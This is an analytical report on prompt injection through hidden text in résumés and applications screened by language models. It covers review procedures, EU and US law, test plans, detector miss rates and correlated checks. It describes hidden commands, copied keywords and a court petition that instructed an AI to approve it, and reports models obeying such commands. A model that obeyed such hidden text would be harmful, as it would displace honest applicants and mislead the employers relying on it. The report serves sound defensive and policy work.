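Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect in January 2027, defines what counts as real human review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and knowledge of the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not default to the system's output.

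In a manipulated file, the page shown on screen differs from the text that the software extracts. The reviewer therefore needs to see both side by side, with any differences highlighted. The extracted text can reveal why a weak résumé scored 9, and comparing it with the page shows which words the applicant concealed.

The reviewer also needs to see the passage behind each point the model awarded. "Strong Python skills, 2 points" is hard to check in a minute, but if the model has to link to the line that mentions Python, the reviewer can easily check that line, or notice that none was cited.

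Finally, reviewers should record a judgement before seeing the model's score or summary, which makes it possible to measure how often they defer to the model. Suppose they initially disagree with it about 100 files and then change their minds to match it on 90. The model may have been right about many of those 90, so someone should check a sample, but a rate that high suggests the review adds little. Wilson and colleagues always showed the advice next to the résumés, so their experiment doesn't test whether judging first would have helped.

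If reviewers judged each application before seeing the model's assessment, 1,500 applications at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. A university that can't spare that time could do this only for applications near the cut-off and a random selection of the others. It should then say that the model decides the remaining applications, with light human supervision.

### Handling a flagged file

When a detector flags a document, the organisation has to decide what score the visible content deserves and whether the person tried to deceive it. It can usually assign the score the same day without accusing anybody. An accusation needs more evidence and a chance for the person to reply.

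1. Save the original upload, the extracted text, the prompt, the model version and the score before anyone converts the file. Conversion can delete hidden text or make it visible. It led one NeurIPS reviewer to blame a paper's authors for text that the conference had added.
2. Have a person find the passage in the original file and confirm that an ordinary reader wouldn't see it, because detectors also flag watermarks and misread lines.
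3. Look for an innocent explanation. If twenty applicants have the same hidden phrase and the same layout, the template's designer probably put it there. Requirements copied from the employer's own advertisement are much harder to explain as an accident, and so is a command to the model. Even then, a CV-writing service may have added the text without telling the applicant.
4. Score the visible content several times and use the average in the ranking, whatever the answer to step 3.
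5. Before imposing any penalty, send the person the exact passage and say where it was. Let them answer to someone who has the power to change the outcome. An honest applicant can often name the template or the person who prepared the file.
6. When a new way of hiding text comes to light, run the new check on stored files from earlier rounds.

In its podcast on the subject, Mintz advises employers to train recruiters to escalate suspicious files, check backgrounds and interview candidates in person. These checks can show whether a hidden claim is true but not who hid it, so they don't replace the applicant's answer.

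Step 6 can reveal who lost a place. Suppose a new check finds hidden text in the files of 12 of the 500 people whom a university admitted last year, and seven of the 12 would not have been admitted on their visible content alone. The next seven applicants in the ranking probably lost places to them. The university can't undo the lost year, but it could invite those applicants to apply again and guarantee that a person will read their applications. The recheck is possible only if the university still has the files. Data protection law limits how long it may keep them, so it should choose a retention period with such rechecks in mind.

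### Deception or a response to an opaque filter

People disagree about whether an applicant who hides keywords has done anything seriously wrong. Mintz describes the practice as trickery and manipulation. The case for this view is that the applicant conceals the text from the one reader who could question it, and if the trick works, someone who didn't use it may lose an interview.

Mintz goes too far in describing the hidden skills, jobs and credentials in the hireEZ résumés as fabricated. Zhang and colleagues checked whether text was hidden and looked deliberate, but not whether it was true, so some of those applicants may have had all the skills they listed in hidden text.

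The opposing view is that an applicant who hides a list of true skills in a résumé is only making sure that a crude filter doesn't overlook them. Software may reject a person within hours, by criteria that the person never sees, some of which have nothing to do with the job. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that LLMs preferred résumés they had written, even when the content was equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who submitted résumés written by humans. Bommasani and colleagues found that one supplier's software can also reject the same person at every employer that uses it.

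This is a good argument against the filter but a weaker one for hiding the text. Software reads visible keywords too, so an applicant with real skills could list them visibly and get the same match. Hiding them helps an honest applicant avoid putting off a human reader with a long, clumsy list, but it also lets a dishonest applicant make claims that no recruiter will question, and the employer can't easily tell the two apart.

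Under a sensible policy, the employer would ignore hidden text that is true or of unknown origin and rank the applicant on the visible page. It would penalise applicants only for hidden commands and for hidden claims it has shown to be false. It should publish this rule beforehand, as ICLR did for its authors. An employer that expects candour should also tell applicants what its software looks for and give them a visible place to list it.

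### Duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in employment and education as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on admission to a school or university, and grading students' work. It makes an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't pose a significant risk, but the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as a model that scores applicants usually does.

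Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the Washington experiment, people who thought poorly of the advice still followed it, so a warning about over-reliance is unlikely to be enough by itself.

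Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their output by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model commit an error. A hidden command fits this description well, but a hidden list of true skills fits less clearly because a model that credits real skills hasn't made an obvious error. It's also debatable whether an applicant whom the employer invited to upload a file is an "unauthorised third party". The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

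None of these duties binds employers or schools yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

The Act may apply even to organisations that use ordinary chatbots. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that HR staff increasingly ask general-purpose models to summarise candidates, draft criteria and rank applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that builds its own résumé scorer on a general model may therefore have to meet Article 15 itself.

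Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

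The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank, which refused a woman a loan. If the court had ruled otherwise, the agency could have said that it made no decision, while the bank could not have explained the score. An employer might make a similar argument, that its software only produces a score and a recruiter decides.

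The case was about credit, but the reasoning carries over to hiring. If recruiters nearly always follow a supplier's ranking, the supplier may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though a person formally makes the final choice. The court didn't say how much independent judgement recruiters must exercise to avoid this. A record of the judgements they made before seeing the score would be useful evidence of independence. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so organisations should check the text in force before relying on one of its exceptions.

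### Duties in the United States

The leading American case, Mobley v. Workday, is about discrimination rather than manipulation, but it may help settle whether a software supplier is liable for hiring decisions. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, several within hours of his application. He and other applicants claim that the software disadvantages people because of race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies.

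Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. She kept the disparate impact claims. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group, whatever the intention. She also accepted for now that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, supported this theory and that the ruling could greatly expand the liability of AI suppliers. A presidential order has since steered federal agencies away from disparate impact claims, but private claimants can still bring them, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

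In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed a group claim of age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two rulings from summer 2026. Judge Lin let the claims under California law continue and refused Workday an early appeal. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday asked her in November to break up the group claim and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions. Lin has scheduled a hearing on the class action for March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

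Several states and cities regulate automated hiring decisions. Mintz (2026) says Colorado, Illinois, New York City and California acted before Connecticut. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Place | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Since 2023 | Independent bias audit; notice to candidates |
| California | Since October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated systems; employers keep records for four years |
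| Illinois | Since January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice to applicants and employees |
| Connecticut | Partly, since October 2026 | Use of an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint; notices from October 2027 |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | Notices, correction of data, human review, records for three years |

Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* notes that a Connecticut court may consider an employer's bias testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start of Colorado's law.

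The Colorado law is the most relevant to manipulation, although it is mainly about transparency. Suppliers will have to tell customers about a system's known limitations and risks, which should include a known weakness to hidden text. If the software materially influenced a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can then ask for human review, but the employer must provide it only as far as is "commercially reasonable". An employer with 50,000 rejected applicants will probably argue that this standard requires little review.

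Two of the law's exceptions could also leave gaps. The law excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reader and produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. A manipulated summary can mislead a reader without containing a score, and the applicant and the employer might disagree about whether it includes such an inference. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. An employer might claim that this exception covers its hidden-text detector, and a person wrongly flagged by the detector could then lose the right to a review.

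### Who answers for someone else's manipulation

When an applicant's hidden text causes a wrong decision, the organisation that made it usually remains responsible. In Connecticut, the organisation can't avoid a discrimination claim by blaming the tool, and in Europe, the SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for a supplier to blame its customer. But these rules don't give every injured person a claim.

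The applicant who lost an interview to someone who manipulated the model has one of the weakest legal positions. Private employers in the United States can generally reject people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and no general rule entitles an applicant to a correct ranking. In the EU, the applicant could contest a solely automated decision, but would first need a reason to suspect that something went wrong. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* reports a similar obstacle to discrimination claims, which experts think are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

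A wrongly flagged person may have a better claim, especially if the detector makes more mistakes about some groups. Text recognition can fail on names with non-English letters, and rejecting every file with invisible text would penalise people who add image descriptions for blind readers. An employer could therefore face a discrimination claim over its defence against manipulation. In Colorado, the flagged person can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data but not "opinions, predictions, scores". It is unclear whether the label "contains manipulated text" counts as a fact or a prediction.

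Whether the employer can recover its losses from the supplier depends mostly on their contract, so the employer should ask the supplier to promise to test the system against hidden text and report new attacks. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Colorado will void clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of such a system. That rule doesn't determine who pays when manipulation causes a bad decision without any discrimination.

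The manipulator can also be punished, at least in some settings. Mintz describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The text was an instruction to the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it. An employer can reject or dismiss someone over a false claim, but has a much weaker case for doing so over a hidden list of true skills, particularly if the employer never published a rule against it.

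European law is clearer on physical harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a diagnostic program is defective and a patient is injured because hidden text made it miss a tumour, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming whoever planted the text. The patient still has to show that the program was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so nobody can use it to claim for a lost job or university place. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

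Courts have not yet decided how much protection against hidden text a careful organisation must have. After several years of public warnings, an employer would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The employer's records may matter as much as its protection against hidden text. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two cases in which employers defeated discrimination claims without a court deciding whether they had used AI. They add that such cases can still raise questions about what the screening process involved. An employer can answer those questions if it has saved the file, the extracted text and the reviewer's first judgement.

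## Testing the workflow and deciding how far to rely on it

An organisation accountable for its decisions needs to know how many of them an applicant could change. It can't list every future attack, but it can test the workflow against attacks that nobody prepared it for. It can then weigh the results against the cost of having people read the files.

### A test plan for unknown attacks

1. Collect several hundred files in the formats applicants really use, from candidates whose qualifications the testers know. Make two copies of each, one with a manipulation and one with harmless text of the same length.
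2. Sort the attacks into kinds, and set some kinds aside before anyone adjusts a defence.
3. Upload the files through the applicants' own portal, so that they meet the same file reader, detector, prompt, cut-off and human review as a real application.
4. Count the manipulated files that cross the cut-off when the harmless copy does not, and record the average change in score as well.
5. Repeat the test with one, several and many manipulators in the same pool.
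6. Freeze every setting, then run the kinds of attack set aside in step 2.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, show how to get files of known quality. Following a method from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), they wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, then made variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. The resulting 210 résumés had an intended ranking, and experts in the fields agreed with it 81% of the time on average.

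Their results also show why step 4 needs both measures. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted every version every time. Testing only the scores would have suggested that the model was enforcing the requirements.

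The test also has to use the real model. Barach reports that fencing off the applicant's text and adding an instruction to treat it as data stopped every attack, but that test used a simulated model that looked for commands only outside the fence, so the protection could hardly fail. Roy and colleagues tried similar protections on four real models. Combining a warning with marks between the applicant's words greatly reduced obedience to hidden commands in two of them, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying them.

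Step 5 is necessary because manipulators also compete with each other. In the experiments by Baxi and colleagues, each manipulator gained less as their number grew. A test with a single manipulator can't show how many honest applicants a group would displace.

### Holding back kinds of attack

A team that tunes a detector on hidden commands and tests it on other hidden commands learns little about how the detector performs on anything else. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how much the kind of attack matters. He set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that threshold for other material. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed, with false alarms on harmless emails and tables in the last column.

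| Detector | Direct prompts (used to set the threshold) | Jailbreaks | Scams and misinformation in documents | Commands in documents | False alarms on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8 | 13.6 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7 | 8.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a judge | 31.2 | 8.1 | 46.7 | 80.5 | 0.1 |

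The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed one in a hundred jailbreaks but more than two-thirds of the commands in documents, such as instructions to translate or encode the answer. Testing it only on jailbreaks would have hidden this weakness. None of these attacks tried to raise a score, so the rates don't apply to hiring, but other detectors may also miss some kinds of attack far more often than others.

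Biswas puts more weight on another finding, that the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. For the first three detectors, this follows largely from the thresholds. They were all below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any missed attack had to score close to 0.

Other detectors have worked well on unfamiliar attacks. *BASIS* (2026) trained detectors on one of six kinds of injection at a time, and each detector still separated manipulated inputs from clean ones for the other five. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that try to make a model reveal its private instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms.

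These results are encouraging, but the held-back attacks were similar to the ones in training. All six kinds in *BASIS* insert a command, and one of them combines several others. An employer should hold back attacks that work differently. For example, it could tune its defences on hidden commands and invented jobs, then test them on copied keywords and false notices about the requirements. It should also hold back some hiding methods and positions in the file, since a detector may learn to recognise white text and still miss altered fonts.

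If a held-back attack succeeds and the team fixes the weakness, that attack becomes part of the tuning set, so the next test needs a new held-back attack.

### What a clean result can show

If none of 300 test attacks changes a decision, then by the rule of three the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. This estimate holds only if the 300 are a fair sample of those attacks. Pasting the same sentence into 300 résumés tests only that sentence, so the result would not cover attacks worded differently.

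The result says nothing about kinds of attack that weren't in the sample. If a share w of real attempts uses untested kinds, the overall success rate could be as high as

0.01(1 − w) + w,

because every untested attempt might succeed. With w at 20%, the limit rises from 1% to almost 21%. More tests of the familiar kinds would barely lower it.

A clean result also expires when the workflow changes:

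- **The model.** Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer that switched models and kept its old cut-off could get a very different shortlist.
- **The prompt.** Chen and Xiao gave Llama 3.1 8B the same résumés as plain text and in the chat format it was trained on. The share of pairs in which it scored the stronger candidate higher rose from 62% to 78%. With Gemma 2 2B, the chat format also improved accuracy, but rewording a résumé then reversed 46% of comparisons instead of 36%.
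- **The file reader.** In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), converting web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, lowered the share of attacks that detectors caught by about 14 to 16 percentage points, although the whole attack was still in the text.

A supplier can change any of these without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice.

### An invented shortlist

This example is invented, but its 1% rate of manipulation is close to what Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés. An employer receives 20,000 applications, 200 of them manipulated, for 500 places on a shortlist. Half of the undetected attempts succeed, and staff rescore every detected application on its visible content. None of the manipulators would have earned a place without manipulation.

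With N applications, a base rate b, recall r and a success rate s for undetected attempts, the number of undeserved places is

U = N × b × (1 − r) × s.

| | Detected | Undetected | Undeserved places | Share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| Check catches 80% | 160 | 40 | 20 | 4% |
| Attackers change method, check catches 20% | 40 | 160 | 80 | 16% |

The check keeps 80 honest applicants from losing their places to manipulators, until the manipulators adapt and take 60 of those places again. An employer that tracked only the number of detected files would see it fall from 160 to 40 and might conclude that cheating had become rare.

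A random audit of the shortlist would reveal the difference. An auditor who thoroughly checks 74 files should find about three manipulated ones in the second row and about twelve in the third. This assumes the auditor can recognise the new method, perhaps by confirming the applicants' claims instead of looking for hidden text.

The employer can also use the formula to work out what share of manipulated files the check must catch. If the employer will accept no more than five undeserved places, the check must catch 95% of manipulated files, including those that use a new method. If the base rate doubled, it would have to catch 97.5%.

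### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the employer adds a second check, and each check misses 10% of manipulated files. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they share a blind spot, the second may miss exactly the files that the first missed, and together they still miss 10%. For two checks that each miss a share m, with a correlation ρ between their failures, the share that gets past both is

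m² + ρm(1 − m).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different LLM judges in one set of models. The middle row of the next table uses that figure only as an illustration, because those models were judging answers rather than detecting attacks.

| Correlation | Files missed by both, out of 200 | Undeserved places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
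| 0.24 | about 6 | about 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

In Biswas's results, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 share a weakness, although they come from different companies. Each missed 104 of the 150 commands in documents. Even if their failures overlapped as little as possible, 58 commands would have got past both.

Adding more models doesn't reliably help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that panels of nine LLM judges carried only as much information as two or three independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that choosing models from different families did not consistently make their errors more varied.

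But a dependent check can still be useful. In *BrowseSafe++*, models that had obeyed injections recognised 74% of them in a separate detection test on the same pages. The detectors also rejected many harmless pages, so an employer would have to count the false alarms before relying on such a check.

A human reviewer may not be an independent check either. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters agreed with an LLM's labels on 924 of 927 values. The recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction before recording their own judgments, so the figure can't show whether the labels were right or the recruiters just accepted them.

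An employer should run every layer on the same manipulated files and count those that get past all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses models that write and test software, recommends measuring dependence again whenever a model is updated. The employer should use the held-back attacks in particular for these tests, because two checks tuned on the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks.

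### Human screening as the alternative

An employer wouldn't necessarily choose better without an LLM, since human screeners are also inconsistent. Mu and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on only 25 of 61 pairs, even when the choice was yes or no. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a study of 736 real applicants in which GPT-4's ratings correlated only weakly with recruiters' ratings. If recruiters also disagree with each other, the weak correlation doesn't show whether the model or the recruiters were wrong, though people often count it against the model.

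People can be biased too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compares 14 models with a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to large US firms. The firms called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had a similar gap of 2.1 points. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or one of up to 3 points in the opposite direction. Replacing people with a model may remove a bias or reverse it, and the result may change with the next version of the model.

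Applicants can also fool a recruiter without hidden text. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied a platform where an LLM interviews applicants and writes a report, in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. For one job, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required technical skill, but the system found they had no proficiency in it. In a sample of 60 interviews, an independent expert agreed with the system on 96% of such classifications.

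The same study gives some of the best evidence in favour of using LLMs. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview, and only some recruiters saw the reports. Candidates shortlisted with the reports passed a final human interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those shortlisted without them. The final interviewers didn't know which group a candidate came from. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the platform, the jobs were junior technical ones, and about three-quarters of invited applicants never completed the interview.

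A larger experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel had AI voice agents or human recruiters interview 70,000 applicants, and recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days, which suggests the recruiters weren't just being more lenient. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, and technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of them.

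In both experiments, the LLM collected new evidence and a person made the decision. The results support that arrangement, but they provide little evidence about a model that reads an applicant's PDF and rejects people by itself. Neither experiment was designed to test prompt injection. Cheating is probably harder for an applicant who has to answer follow-up questions than for one who only has to paste a hidden sentence into a file, but an applicant could still get answers from another LLM during the interview.

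### Five degrees of reliance

The table compares five ways to use an LLM for the invented shortlist. Reading times are based on 48 seconds per résumé, the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. At that pace, one person would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks of work, to read 20,000 résumés.

| Role of the LLM | What a successful manipulation obtains | What it costs to avoid | Evidence that would justify this role |
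|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing from a model, though a visible lie can fool a recruiter | 267 hours of reading, plus checks on claims | Recruiters agree about the same files and catch planted lies |
| Extracts facts | A false fact in the applicant's record | Comparing facts with the page and confirming the important ones | The model rarely invents or overlooks a qualification |
| Orders files for human reading | An earlier reading, or the only chance of one if readers stop partway | Reading every file, or a random share of those ranked low | Random samples of unread files contain few strong applicants |
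| Recommends | A reader who already leans towards yes | Having readers judge first, without the advice | Readers reject bad recommendations planted as a test |
| Decides | The place itself | Audits, outside confirmation and appeals that a person hears | Held-back attacks and ordinary errors together do no more harm than human screening |

Extraction is safer than judgement, but it needs to be tested separately. Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark whether each qualification was present in a résumé. All of them reliably detected added qualifications, but when the researchers removed required ones, the detection rate ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. Even without an attack, an employer using MiniMax-M3 would have credited many applicants with qualifications they hadn't claimed.

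A model that ranks files can be unfair simply because of the order in which it sees them. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem. If staff then read only the top 2,000 files, they spend about 27 hours instead of 267, but the model's ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 18,000 applicants.

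A careful reader can check the reasons a model gives for its recommendation. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request or hidden command reversed a model's decision, Roy and colleagues found a new fault in the stated reasons, such as a claim that the applicant had a required qualification they lacked. When the decision stayed the same, new faults appeared in only 0.4% of cases. The weak résumés in that test lacked three required qualifications, so the faults were probably easier to spot than they would be with a nearly qualified applicant.

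Letting the model decide requires the most evidence, and the law may forbid it or require human review on request. It can be reasonable where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with a practice quiz that students can retake. Letting the model choose the shortlist would save 267 hours of reading. If the check worked well, 20 applicants would lose their places to manipulators, or one for every 13 hours saved. If attackers then changed their method, the rate would rise to about one for every three hours saved.

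Hidden text doesn't sway a recruiter who reads only the visible page, so the losses it causes come on top of any mistakes that the model and recruiters share. An LLM could make up for these losses if it were much better than recruiters at judging files that haven't been manipulated. To find out, the employer can take a set of files of known quality, manipulate some of them, give the same set to the model and its recruiters, and compare the two shortlists.
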